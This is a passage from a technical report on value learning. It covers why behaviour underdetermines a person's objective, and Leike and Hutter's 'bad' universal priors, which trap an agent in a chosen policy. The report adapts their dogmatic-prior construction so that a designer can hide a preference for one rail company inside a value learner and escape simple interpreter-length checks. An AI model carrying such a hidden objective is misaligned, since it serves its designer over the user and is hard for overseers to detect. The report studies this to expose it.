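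A gap of d bits multiplies R by (2^d − 1)/(2^d + 1), which is 0.33 for one bit and 0.998 for ten. If the learner only has to choose between actions, only the sign matters, and a one-bit gap in favour of the wrong objective does as much harm as a hundred-bit one. The size of the gap matters when the learner can also give up some score to get information. Suppose the gap is three bits and R gives one action a score of 1 and the other −1. Acting now has an expected score of 0.78, while acting with knowledge of the true objective would score 1. The learner should give up as much as 0.22 to find out which objective is true, but it can't find out by watching Alice for longer.

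### What a known planner leaves open

If the designer fixes the planner, R and −R predict opposite choices, so a few observations tell them apart. Most research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, fixes the planner in this way. Recent work describes what remains ambiguous even then.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the main theorem for people who plan ahead and follow the noisy choice rule common in reward learning. In a fixed environment, two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by a potential. This means that one can turn r into the other by choosing a number Φ(s) for each state s and setting

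r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β·E[Φ(s′) | s, a] − Φ(s),

where a is the action, s′ the next state and β the rate at which the person discounts the future. Suppose that Φ is 5 for Crewe station and zero elsewhere, and ignore discounting. Boarding a train to Crewe earns 5 extra points and leaving Crewe costs 5, so a journey through Crewe ends up with the same total as before.

The ambiguity is harmless until the environment changes. If the railway reroutes the 9.05 past Crewe without stopping, a learner that had attached the extra 5 points to boarding the 9.05 still counts them, but Ana no longer loses them by leaving Crewe, so the learner overvalues that train. A universal prior may well help here, because leaving out Φ usually makes a program shorter, although no theorem guarantees that the objective without Φ is the shortest in its group.

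*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theorem to more general environments and shows that behaviour also does not determine the scores of situations the person has no chance of reaching. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes, adds that behaviour does not determine the scale of the reward, because a traveller who cares twice as much about everything but chooses with twice the noise behaves the same as before. For a learner that averages several objectives, the scale alone can change which train it books.

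A person may also have too few options for their choices to reveal much about their objective. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies a player who responds to another player's strategy and whose reward depends on d unknown numbers. If the responder has fewer than d + 1 actions, observing a single pair of strategies can't determine the reward. With three actions and five unknowns, for example, there are only two equations for five quantities. The paper therefore looks for a reward that would lead to approximately the same responses, but finds that even this isn't always possible.

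*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that a learned reward will carry over to new environments, even without complete identification, if the environments it was learned from differ enough that their tables of transition probabilities are linearly independent. So with the right planner, a designer can remove most of the practical ambiguity by varying the environment.

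*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if the method assumes the wrong planner, the reward it recovers is still well defined but need not be the person's own. Beliefs cause a similar problem. Ana may take the slow train because she wrongly thinks it is the fast one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the study of partial identifiability from an agent's rewards to its whole model of the world.

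### Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs

Armstrong and Mindermann drop the assumption that the planner is known. Their learner knows the environment and what the person would do in every state, so it has nothing left to observe. It has to split this behaviour, called the policy π, into a planner p and an objective R such that p(R) = π. Any pair that satisfies this equation is compatible with the behaviour.

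Without further assumptions, any objective R is compatible with the policy π, because R can be paired with a planner that outputs π whatever objective it receives. Researchers often get around such impossibility results by preferring simpler hypotheses, so Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether Kolmogorov complexity can pick out the right pair. They start with three pairs that anyone would reject as accounts of a human being.

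| Pair | What it implies about Ana | What a learner would do with that objective |
|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | She wants nothing and follows a fixed routine | Anything, because every outcome scores zero |
| (p_g, R_π) | She wants to do exactly what she does | Copy her, mistakes included |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | She hates what she does and always picks the worst action | Avoid whatever she would have done |

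The planner p_π ignores its input and returns π. In each state, the objective R_π gives 1 to the action Ana would take and 0 to all others. The greedy planner p_g takes the action with the highest immediate score, and −p_g takes the one with the lowest.

Six basic operations are enough to construct these pairs from any compatible pair:

- f₁ attaches the zero objective to a planner.
- f₂ attaches the greedy planner to an objective.
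- f₃ applies a planner to its objective and returns the policy.
- f₄ negates both members of a pair.
- f₅ turns a policy π into the planner p_π.
- f₆ turns a policy π into the objective R_π.

Starting from (p, R), for example, f₃ gives π, f₅ turns this into p_π, and f₁ attaches the zero objective to produce (p_π, 0). Using f₃, f₆ and f₂ in turn gives (p_g, R_π), and a further f₄ gives (−p_g, −R_π). With f₄ used alone, that makes four conversions. A language L is c-reasonable if none of the four ever lengthens the shortest description of a pair by more than c bits:

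K_L(F(p, R)) − K_L(p, R) ≤ c for every pair (p, R) and each conversion F.

Every programming language satisfies this for some c, because each conversion is a fixed computation, so the condition is informative only if c is small. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if its c seems intuitively low, and they argue that ordinary languages qualify. For instance, the greedy planner needs only a loop, a comparison and a stored value.

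To prove that the degenerate pairs are simple, let m be the complexity of the simplest pair compatible with π. The conversions turn that pair into each of the three degenerate pairs, so each has complexity at most m + c. They are also compatible with π, so none has complexity below m, and all three are therefore within c bits of the minimum.

Every pair (p, R) differs in complexity from its negative (−p, −R) by at most c bits, because applying f₄ to either one gives the other and adds at most c bits.

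Armstrong and Mindermann describe pairs within c bits of each other as having comparable complexity. That is fair for someone weighing theories by hand, but a learner with weights of 2^(−K) turns a 20-bit gap into odds of about a million to one, and will act with near certainty on whichever pair is shorter. In Python, an objective that scores journeys by minus the number of changes needs a minus sign, while its negative doesn't. The planner that picks the maximum and the one that picks the minimum have names of equal length. At eight bits a character, the missing minus sign therefore gives odds of 256 to one that Ana loves changing trains but picks the journeys with the fewest changes. If the designer had recorded direct connections instead of changes, the objective that favours changing trains would have needed the minus sign, and the odds would have been reversed.

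Counting running time as well as program length doesn't single out the true objective. Ana's fixed routine runs as fast as any description of her behaviour can, so (p_π, 0) stays near the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the other two degenerate pairs also stay near it if planners can read an objective's source code. Requiring the planner and the objective to be similarly complex doesn't help either, because one can use the fixed routine in half of all states and the greedy planner in the other half, and divide the complexity between planner and objective in any proportion.

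### How much depends on the language

Armstrong and Mindermann point out an exception to the result. If a language encodes the true pair as the single character "0" and gives every other pair an extremely long description, the true pair has by far the shortest description. They add that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

A language can give the true pair a description 1,000 bits shorter than its negative's only if negating that pair takes at least 1,000 bits, so the language is not c-reasonable for any c below 1,000. Ordinary languages can negate a pair in far fewer bits. A designer could make negation take that many bits only by deciding which pair should have the short description. Someone who can decide that already knows what the person wants, so the language would simply store that answer.

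An ordinary language could still favour the true pair by a few bits, which would be enough for the learner to act correctly, as the 3-bit example shows. But this would be luck. Another language with an equally small c could reverse the order, and the designer could not tell from Ana's behaviour which language favoured the true pair.

### Whether the true pair is the simplest

The proofs concern the degenerate pairs and the negatives, and don't establish how complex the true pair is. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that a reasonable pair, one that fits human judgements about bias and rationality, has complexity well above the minimum. They offer three arguments for this.

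They first point to how detailed human biases are. In anchoring, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes what people will pay. A full account must specify how strong this effect is for each product, such as chocolate or wine, and for each person. They also argue that judgements of rationality contain many contingent choices. American and Indian participants in a 1984 study explained the same behaviour differently, and in a 1974 study some people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. Finally, thousands of years of thought about rationality have not produced a simple rule for inferring biases and desires from behaviour.

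A strong objection to this argument is that it seems to apply equally to physics. Physicists split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions. This split also has degenerate versions, such as an empty initial state with a law that lists every event, or an initial state that contains the list and a law that does nothing. The true laws are intricate, people have searched for them for centuries, and they contain information about what would have happened under other conditions, which the history alone lacks. Yet few physicists would conclude from this that simplicity is no guide to the laws.

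The objection succeeds against the arguments as stated. A pair can be very complex and still be the simplest way to produce very complex behaviour. A pair can also contain more than the behaviour without taking more bits to describe. Kolmogorov complexity has an accounting rule that makes this exact. Up to a small constant,

K(p, R) = K(π) + K(p, R | π*),

where π* is the shortest program for the behaviour and the last term is the number of bits needed to specify the pair for someone who already has that program. The conjecture amounts to the claim that this term is large. If the shortest program for Ana's behaviour works by running a planner on an objective, one can read off both parts cheaply and the conjecture is false. If it works by simulating neurons, the term includes everything needed to say which activity counts as wanting and which as error.

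Armstrong and Mindermann's discussion of biases is the best evidence that the term is large. A reasonable pair determines how far Ana falls short of her own objective in every state, and the shortfall varies in complicated ways. Under each degenerate pair, it is the same everywhere. Unless some short rule can derive the varying shortfalls from her behaviour, the reasonable pair must take more bits than the degenerate ones. Nobody has found such a rule, but this isn't strong evidence that none exists, because nobody has found the shortest program for a person's behaviour either.

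The comparison with physics is also weaker than it looks. Physicists see the same laws operate on many different states and can set up new ones, while an observer of Ana sees her planner operate on only one objective, hers. Someone who only wants forecasts can use any split that predicts well. But *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* points out that the aim of attributing preferences to people here is to satisfy them, which is a different task from predicting behaviour.

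So the conjecture is plausible but open. Even if it is false, a value learner would gain only a limited amount, because the proofs cap the true pair's advantage. Suppose that, in some language, the true pair is 3 bits shorter than each of the three degenerate pairs and the negative. If these were the only candidates, the true pair would have a probability of 2/3. The two readings based on R_π would cancel, the zero objective would contribute nothing, and the learner would act on about 0.58R. That is a good outcome for Ana, but it depends on the same 3 bits as before.

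If the true pair is instead 100 bits longer than the degenerate ones, R has practically no influence. The learner copies Ana if the shorter degenerate pair contains R_π, and avoids everything she would do if it contains −R_π.

### Acting without a prior

A designer might prefer not to assign weights to equivalent objectives at all. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the set of all rewards that fit the feedback the feasible set. Their learner picks the option with the smallest worst-case loss over that set. They call this loss the uninformativeness of the feedback, and the designer can use it to judge whether the learner knows enough for the task. They point out that most existing methods pick one reward from the set arbitrarily and treat it as the truth.

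This removes the reference machine from the decision, and it works well when a known planner keeps the feasible set small. With an unknown planner, the set contains both R and −R. Suppose R scores one ticket 1 and the other −1. Buying either ticket risks a loss of 2, so the cautious learner tosses a coin to choose between them, which guarantees an expected loss of 1 under both objectives. This agrees with a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the learner does, some objective makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the theorem to their own setting.

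Another option is to keep several priors, perhaps one for each plausible reference machine, and guard against the worst of them. More data won't narrow the resulting range of odds between R and −R, because the odds stay fixed under every prior in the set. The designer must also decide when to apply the worst case, as *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) shows. In the paper's example, an official must approve or reject a policy whose local effect is only partly revealed by a study done elsewhere. If the official applies the worst case before seeing the data, always approving has a worst expected loss of zero, the same as always rejecting. If the official uses the same priors but applies the worst case separately after each possible result, always approving has a worst expected loss of 2p − 1, where p is the chance that the study points the right way. For a study that is right nine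 times in ten, this loss is 0.8, so the official should reject.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to give the learner normative assumptions. These are claims that nobody can deduce from behaviour alone, about which objectives are likely or what counts as roughly rational. People often agree when they judge one another's motives, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people already share such assumptions.

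A plausible assumption is that people usually get more of what they want than random choices would give them. This eliminates the negative of the true pair, because if Ana does better than chance on R, she does worse than chance on −R. It also eliminates (p_π, 0), because nobody can do better than chance on an objective that assigns zero to everything. It eliminates (−p_g, −R_π) too, because under that pair Ana always does as badly as possible. But it doesn't eliminate (p_g, R_π), under which Ana wants exactly what she does and so always does as well as possible. Ruling out that pair requires a further assumption about which of her actions are mistakes.

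Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, shows how much has to be settled by such assumptions. A person bids for chocolate after hearing a random number, and the seller describes milk chocolate as "sweet" and dark as "sour". Suppose the person bids £9 for milk after a high number and £7 after a low one, and £7 and £5 for dark. The number may be biasing the bids, or the bidder may enjoy naming a price close to a number they just heard. The bids for milk may be higher because the bidder prefers it, because the bidder prefers dark but is swayed by the seller's words when bidding, or because the bidder prefers dark but enjoys chocolate more when someone calls it sweet. Combining the two explanations of the number's effect with the three explanations of the higher bids for milk gives six pairs, all consistent with the same bids. Choosing among six equally likely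 pairs takes about 2.6 bits of information that the bids don't contain.

Letting the bidder choose the number might show whether they enjoy matching it or are merely biased. Someone who enjoys matching it would choose a low number to save money, while a biased bidder would have no such reason. Armstrong replies that this test relies on unstated assumptions, such as that people want money and are fairly good at getting it. Without these, one can also explain the new result by giving the fully rational bidder another taste. Armstrong expects full rationality to remain the simpler explanation however many experiments one runs, though this depends on the unproved conjecture.

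Researchers can also try to learn the planner separately. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the rewards are known and using it to learn how to infer rewards from behaviour. For example, paying volunteers to find the cheapest ticket would show how people search when they want a low price. Such tasks show the planner working on more than one objective, which ordinary observation does not. The method still assumes that the volunteers adopted the objective they were paid for, and that they plan in the same way when they book their own travel. A planner that behaves normally in paid tasks and follows a fixed routine elsewhere would also fit all the data.

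Inferring a person's objectives from their brain runs into a similar difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. A reader of the code can tell which Alice wants money only by trusting that the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance. Neurons have no labels, so interpreting them requires a theory of what they represent.

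Each of these remedies changes the weights on planner–objective pairs, so adopting one means choosing a prior. Armstrong and Mindermann make the dependence explicit. The probability of the behaviour given an objective is

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) · P(p),

which has no value until someone specifies P(p), the probability of each planner. The assumption that people do better than chance sets some pairs to zero, and a milder version would only reduce their weight. Lowering a pair's weight has the same effect on its odds as lengthening its shortest program, so a designer could get the same result by changing the reference machine. Stating the assumption openly has the advantage that Ana can read "people usually do better than chance at getting what they want" and object to it, which she could hardly do with a choice of instruction set.

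## Reference machines built to favour a chosen objective, and the search for a natural one

A designer can build a preference for a particular objective into a value learner's reference machine, and the resulting prior still counts as universal. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter used this freedom to construct machines on which an ideal agent behaves absurdly and never discovers its mistake. Defenders of universal priors usually reply that such machines are unnatural, so they need an account of what makes a machine natural.

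### Giving half the weight to one objective

A prior is universal if every computable hypothesis has a positive weight and the weights add up to at most one. Suppose a designer who owns shares in a rail company, Northway, starts from an ordinary universal prior over objectives. The designer halves every weight and adds the freed weight to the objective that scores a journey 1 if it is on a Northway train and 0 otherwise. Every objective still has a positive weight and the total is still at most one, so the new prior is also universal.

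Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove the general version as a lemma. If ξ is the weighted average of all hypotheses under a universal prior and ρ is any single hypothesis, then

ξ′ = qξ + q′ρ

is also such an average, for any fractions q > 0 and q′ ≥ 0 that add up to at most one. The proof takes one line: multiply all the old weights by q and add q′ to the weight of ρ.

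The same trick can be applied to the reference machine itself. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller starts with an ordinary machine, U_nice, and a string s recording a million coin tosses. Almost certainly no short program on U_nice prints s, so U_nice gives s a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). He then defines a second machine, U_bad, which prints s if the input is 0 and, if the input starts with 1, runs the rest of it on U_nice. U_bad can run any U_nice program with one extra bit of input, so it is universal, yet it gives s a probability of more than one half. If s is instead the program for the Northway objective, U_bad is the shareholder's machine and gives that program a probability of more than one half.

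For a learner that only watches Ana buy tickets, the damage is limited. If her true objective takes 20 bits on the ordinary machine, it starts about 20 bits behind the Northway objective. When the two objectives favour opposite tickets and Ana picks her favourite 73.1 per cent of the time, about 30 purchases make up the difference. The trick does lasting damage when the learner gets no evidence against the favoured hypothesis. This happens with an objective and its negative, which predict the same behaviour if the planner is also reversed. It can also happen when the learner's own actions determine what evidence it receives, as in Leike and Hutter's examples.

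### An agent for which all actions are equally good

Leike and Hutter study AIXI, a reward maximiser with a universal prior. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are environments, which are programs that give the probability of each observation and reward after any series of actions. AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected reward, averaged over all environments.

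Their first example, the indifference prior, concerns an agent that cares only about its first m steps and has two actions, 0 and 1. They build a new machine U′ from an ordinary machine U. U′ treats the first m bits of every program as a key s and the remainder p as an ordinary program for U. In symbols,

U′(sp, a) = U(p, a xor s),

where "xor" flips each action whose key bit is 1 and leaves the others alone.

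Suppose the agent lives for one step and can go left or right. Every environment now comes in two versions, one with the key 0 and one with the key 1, and the second swaps left and right. If going left earns 0.9 in one version, going right earns 0.9 in the other. The versions have equal length and so equal weight, which gives both actions the same expected reward. If the agent lives longer, each step has its own key bit. Learning the bit for one step doesn't help the agent at the next, so its actions never change its expected reward. All policies are therefore optimal, and the agent's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

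Leike and Hutter accept that this machine is unnatural. No program on it has m bits or fewer, and the key has to match the agent's lifetime. If the agent lives longer and the machine stays the same, the theorem no longer holds. They point out a similar weakness in pure prediction. The length of the shortest program for a fully determined sequence limits the number of wrong predictions, but this limit is no help over the first m steps if every program is longer than m bits.

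### An agent that never leaves a policy

The second example, the dogmatic prior, can make the agent follow almost any policy the designer likes. Let π be a policy that some program can compute. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ while the agent follows π. If the agent ever takes a different action, ν gives it zero reward from then on, an outcome they call hell. They then mix the two:

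ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small number chosen by the designer. By the mixing lemma, ξ′ comes from a universal prior.

ν and ξ give the same probability to everything the agent observes while it follows π, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds of ν to ξ at 1 to ε. With ε = 0.01, the agent assigns ν a probability of 1/(1 + ε), or about 99 per cent, however long it follows π.

Now compare the two courses of action. Leaving π is worth nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most

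ε/(1 + ε) = 0.01/1.01 ≈ 0.0099.

Following π has the same value under ξ and the dogmatic prior, because they make the same predictions for an agent that follows π. So the agent follows π whenever its value under ξ is above 0.01. For example, if π earns 0.2 under ξ and another policy would earn 0.95, the dogmatic agent values the other policy at about 0.0094 and follows π. It deviates only if it expects π to earn almost nothing, and the designer can lower that threshold by choosing a smaller ε.

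This proof treats the whole mixture ξ as one of the agent's hypotheses. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, adapts it to classes of environments that don't contain their own mixture. He gives every environment a twin that punishes departures from π, and moves a share 1 − ε of the environment's weight to the twin. The limit on the value of departing from π becomes ε, which is 0.01 in the example. The agent can still learn which environment it is in, because its observations shift weight between pairs, each made up of an environment and its twin. Within each pair, the twin continues to have at least 99 times the weight of the original environment.

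Dogmatic agents can do badly even on very simple tasks. When choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts, such an agent can stay for ever on any machine that pays something. In a game that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, it can follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which earns an average of 1/3, while guessing at random earns 1/2.

Some agents are not vulnerable. One that cares only about its next reward is unaffected by the prospect of hell later, and it does succeed at predicting bits. Another is an agent whose hypotheses include only environments in which no mistake is permanent. This rules out hell, and the agent eventually acts optimally under some further conditions on how far ahead it looks. But restricting the hypotheses in this way means giving up the universal prior.

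### Why the invariance theorem doesn't extend to acting

While it follows π, the dogmatic agent makes the same forecasts as an agent with the ordinary prior. Its estimate of what π will earn converges to the truth, but it is wrong about the actions it doesn't take.

A learner that only predicts receives the same data whichever hypotheses it favours. A wrong hypothesis makes wrong forecasts and loses weight, and changing the machine can only delay this. Li and Teng show that a guarantee about average predictive performance keeps its form when the machine changes. If the change alters each hypothesis's complexity by at most c bits, no hypothesis's weight grows by more than a factor of 4^c. Up to 2^c comes from the change in program length, and up to another 2^c from rescaling the weights to sum to one. The bound is 16,384 for c = 7 and 2^1,000 for c = 500, but it doesn't grow with the number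 of predictions.

An acting agent's hypotheses can agree about everything that follows from its present policy but disagree about what would happen if it did something else. If it never deviates from that policy, it never gets the data that would distinguish them. An agent that believes leaving π leads to hell therefore avoids the only experiment that could refute this belief. Leike and Hutter conclude that no invariance theorem is possible for AIXI. They show that changing the reference machine can lower AIXI's expected reward, measured with the original prior, from the highest possible to arbitrarily close to the lowest.

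Extra exploration can undo this. Leike proves that an agent using Thompson sampling does as well as the best policy in the long run, whichever positive weights it starts with. Such an agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. A dogmatic agent with ε = 0.01 that acted this way would draw an ordinary environment about one time in a hundred, and would then probably leave π and discover that doing so does not lead to hell.

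But sometimes the threat is real, because an agent that tries everything will also try actions that lead into traps, environments it can't get out of. Leike, crediting the philosopher Toby Ord, writes in his thesis that the agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal, meaning optimal in the long run. He can rule out large cumulative losses only for environments that let the agent recover from its mistakes. A value learner explores by doing things that, as far as it can tell, people may hate. Ana can recover from a badly chosen train, but a bad treatment may do lasting harm to Russell's seriously ill patient.

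### The same construction with objectives

Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior covers only hypotheses about environments. This report adapts their proof to extend the prior to learned objectives.

Suppose the ticket program books all Ana's journeys and she rates each one from 0 to 1, exactly as her objective scores it. Let π be the policy of booking a Northway train whenever one is available. For every objective u, the designer defines a twin, u^π, which gives the same scores as u as long as the program has followed π, but scores everything 0 once the program has deviated from it. The designer then moves 99 per cent of each objective's weight to its twin. Every objective keeps a positive weight, so the prior is still universal.

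Ana wants short journeys. Her ratings soon favour "short journey" and its twin over "low price", "few changes" and their twins, so the program learns that she cares about time. It doesn't learn which of the two is right, because both predict the same ratings for Northway journeys. Northway's trains are slow, and Ana rates them 0.3 on average. She would rate a rival's train 0.9, but the program values it at 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, so it keeps booking Northway. Its forecasts would still match her ratings, and most of its beliefs about her would be true.

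A single booking with the rival would rule out the twin, because Ana would rate the journey 0.9 and the twin predicts 0. Unlike with an objective and its negative, decisive evidence is available here, but the program has no reason to make the booking.

The analogy with Leike and Hutter's theorem is imperfect. Their environments emit rewards, so an agent that departs from π would observe the punishment as a run of zeros. For a value learner, the zero is only a score under one hypothesis, and it appears in the data only if someone reports how much they liked the result. If Ana never rates the bookings and the program observes only the tickets she buys herself, the two objectives may be observationally equivalent even when the program departs from π.

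The value learner is easier to correct in another respect. An environment doesn't reveal the results of actions the agent hasn't taken, but Ana can say what she thinks of them. If she says she would have preferred the rival's train, the twin loses most of its weight without the program departing from its policy. The program may never ask her, because asking is also a departure if the policy contains no questions. Ana then has to volunteer the remark, and the planner has to treat it as evidence of what she wants rather than as a slip of the tongue.

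The twin also depends on the outcome space, because it has to score the program's whole record of bookings, which Dewey's interaction histories would contain. If objectives scored only journeys, each would have to give a rival's train the same score whether the program or Ana booked it, and Ana's own purchases would count against the twin.

Finally, the theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1. If scores have no upper limit, an objective with 1 per cent of the weight can still determine the booking, provided it scores the rival's train more than 100 times as high as Northway's.

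### Judging machines by how well their agents perform

Müller points out that all universal machines are equal in the theory, so the objection that nobody would use the machines in these examples has no basis there. He agrees that 2^(−1,000,000) is a better answer than one half for the probability of his string. But it is hard to say what is wrong with U_bad without simply listing the machines one dislikes.

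One could try ranking machines by the success of the agents that use them. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence in 2007 that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments. But it weights the environments with a universal prior, so it needs a reference machine of its own. Leike and Hutter show how far the choice of that machine can distort the scores. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.999 to an environment in which one first action earns a reward of 1 for ever and the other earns 0 for ever. Any agent that starts with the rewarded action then scores above 0.999, and any agent that starts with the other scores below 0.001.

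A designer can make an ordinary AIXI score very badly by choosing which action the reference machine favours. They can also choose a machine on which doing nothing comes within any given margin of the top score. AIXI always comes first when the measure uses the same machine as the agent, so the ranking can't show that one machine is better than another.

### Müller's random walk through the machines

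Müller looked for a standard that needs no reference machine, based on the idea that unnatural machines are hard to emulate. For example, U_bad can emulate U_nice after reading a single 1, but U_nice needs the whole million-bit string before it can emulate U_bad.

He turned this into a random process. A universal machine that has read one bit of its input behaves, on the rest of the input, like some other machine. So one can start with any universal machine and feed it random bits, skipping any that would make it lose its universality, and it will turn into one machine after another. If the process spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, those shares would be natural weights. They would form a stationary distribution that didn't depend on the starting machine.

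A simplified version with only two machines shows the appeal. If the process moves from U_bad to U_nice with probability 1/2 and back with probability 2^(−1,000,000), the flows in the two directions balance when U_bad has a weight of about 2^(−999,999), which is practically zero, as one would want.

With all universal machines included, no stationary distribution exists. Müller proves this with a sequence of machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, which he compares to a computer virus. M₁ reads one bit, M₂ reads two and M₃ reads three. If all the bits a machine reads are zeros, it turns into an ordinary universal machine U, and otherwise it turns into the next machine in the sequence. Each of them can still become U, so each is universal. The chance of never leaving the sequence is

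(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)… ≈ 0.289.

A process that starts at M₁ therefore has about a 29 per cent chance of moving for ever to machines it has never visited. Since every universal machine can turn into every other, this is enough to drive the long-run share of each machine to zero.

Smaller sets of machines can have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, every machine in the set resets to one chosen machine whenever a particular string of bits appears in the input. If the string is two bits long, the chosen machine gets at least a quarter of the total weight. But someone has to choose that machine and string. Even where natural weights exist, Müller's general bounds on them are loose enough to allow a machine like U_bad up to twice the weight of U_nice, because such a machine can emulate U_nice using one bit.

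### Why renaming defeats the search

Müller's second proof matters more for objectives. Suppose σ is a computable, reversible renaming of outputs, such as swapping all zeros and ones. Every machine C has a renamed version that runs C and then applies σ to the result. If C turns into D after reading a certain bit, the renamed C turns into the renamed D after reading the same bit. The network of emulations therefore has the same structure after renaming, so no method that uses only the network can favour an output over its renamed counterpart.

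If a set of machines has a stationary distribution and contains, for each of its machines, the version whose outputs are renamed by σ, then an output and its renamed counterpart must have equal probability. The set of all universal machines contains these versions for every renaming, and renamings can carry any output to infinitely many others. These outputs would all need the same positive probability, which is impossible because the total would be infinite. Restricting the set doesn't produce a unique answer either, because the renamed version of a suitable set is just as suitable, and the designer still has to choose between them.

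Reversing a planner and its objective is a renaming of this kind. Suppose one bit in the description of each planner–objective pair determines whether to negate both. Flipping this bit is computable and reversible. On any set of machines that includes the flipped versions and has a stationary distribution, (p, R) and (−p, −R) have equal probability by Müller's symmetry theorem, so the average of R and −R is zero. If these were the only candidates, a value learner with this prior wouldn't work against Ana, but it would have no reason to help her.

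Müller argues, but does not prove, the broader claim that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail, because there is always more than one way to encode things as strings. The argument is convincing for any standard based only on how machines relate to one another. Facts from outside the mathematics, such as which machines engineers find easy to build, could break the symmetry. They might well rule out U_bad, but they are much less likely to determine whether a programming language should have a short word for "changes" or for "direct connections". A choice like that was enough to reverse the odds between an objective and its negative in the Python example.

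### Short interpreters in both directions

A more practical standard, which goes back to Hutter's 2005 book on AIXI, starts from a trusted machine U and admits only machines that U can interpret with a short program. One can add the opposite requirement, that the new machine must also be able to interpret U with a short program. The first requirement excludes U_bad, since U_nice needs about a million bits to run it. Leike gives upper limits for his three bad machines:

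| Machine | Bits U needs to run it | Bits it needs to run U |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior, lifetime m | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic prior, policy π | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |
| Gödel prior | K(U) + K(PA) + a constant | 0 |

K(U) is the length of the shortest program that makes U imitate itself. PA is Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers.

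The indifference prior fails the second requirement if the agent lives long enough. The ordinary machine can describe the length of a million-step lifetime in a few dozen bits, but the constructed machine needs a million bits to describe the ordinary machine.

The dogmatic prior is much harder to exclude. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 bits to run the ordinary one, and with ε at one in a million it needs 20. The number of bits the ordinary machine needs to run the dogmatic one depends mainly on the policy. An elaborate policy with a 10,000-bit description may need an interpreter of about that length, which a strict limit would exclude. But "do nothing" and "always book Northway" take very few bits to describe, so a limit generous enough to admit ordinary programming languages would probably also admit dogmatic machines for simple policies like these. Armstrong and Mindermann's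 condition of c-reasonableness has a similar gap, since it caps the advantage a language can give an objective over its negative but doesn't determine which of the two is favoured.

The Gödel prior has a different kind of fault. Leike designed it to target AIXItl, a computable approximation to AIXI that acts on a policy only after proving that the policy does not overstate its reward. His machine first spends some time searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. If it found one, it would output a reward of 2, which is above the maximum. If arithmetic is consistent, this never happens, so the machine gives the same outputs as U for every input and needs no extra bits to run U. But Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so no proof in that system can rule out the false reward, and AIXItl never approves any policy. Two machines can therefore give the same program lengths and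 still produce very different agents when those agents are computable approximations.

Leike and Hutter raise the more basic objection that the standard "just pushes the choice" back to the trusted machine. Two designers who trust different machines will admit different sets of machines. If the trusted machine is the dogmatic one, it passes perfectly, since it needs no interpreter to run its own programs.

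### Averaging over machines or agreeing on one

A designer who can't single out one machine might average over all of them. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, studies a predictor that does this, with a second prior that spreads weight over the universal machines. He proves that any such average is itself an ordinary universal prior. More surprisingly, every ordinary universal prior is such an average. To show this for a given prior ξ, he takes some average c over all machines, removes a small share δ of it from ξ and rescales what is left. The remainder, ξ′, is again a universal prior, so it belongs to one of the machines in the average, and

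ξ = (1 − δ)ξ′ + δc.

The theorem also applies to the dogmatic prior, which is an average over all machines with nearly all the weight on one. Requiring an average over machines therefore excludes nothing until someone chooses the weights.

The second layer of Young's predictor lets it learn which machines suit a body of data. After seeing the records of thousands of travellers, it would give more weight to machines on which such records have short descriptions, which would help it forecast the next traveller's purchases. Young proves that the predictor's average excess error falls to zero as the dataset grows.

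*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) instead recommends that everyone adopt one machine as a Schelling point, an option people choose because each expects the others to choose it. People could still write programs in their favourite languages by adding interpreters to a personal store of background information. The paper explicitly includes the influence of this store in its error bounds and suggests choosing a shared machine that keeps the constants in its proofs small.

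Agreeing on a common machine would make hidden preferences easier to find, because a designer who wanted the Northway policy would have to put it in an interpreter that others could read. It wouldn't remove them, because the same paper notes that any finite store of information can be built into the description of another machine. A learner with the common machine and a dogmatic interpreter acts like a learner with a dogmatic machine. Agreement also wouldn't solve Ana's problem. If every company adopted the same machine, their programs would start with the same odds between an objective and its negative, and they could all be wrong about her.

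### Using only conclusions that hold on every machine

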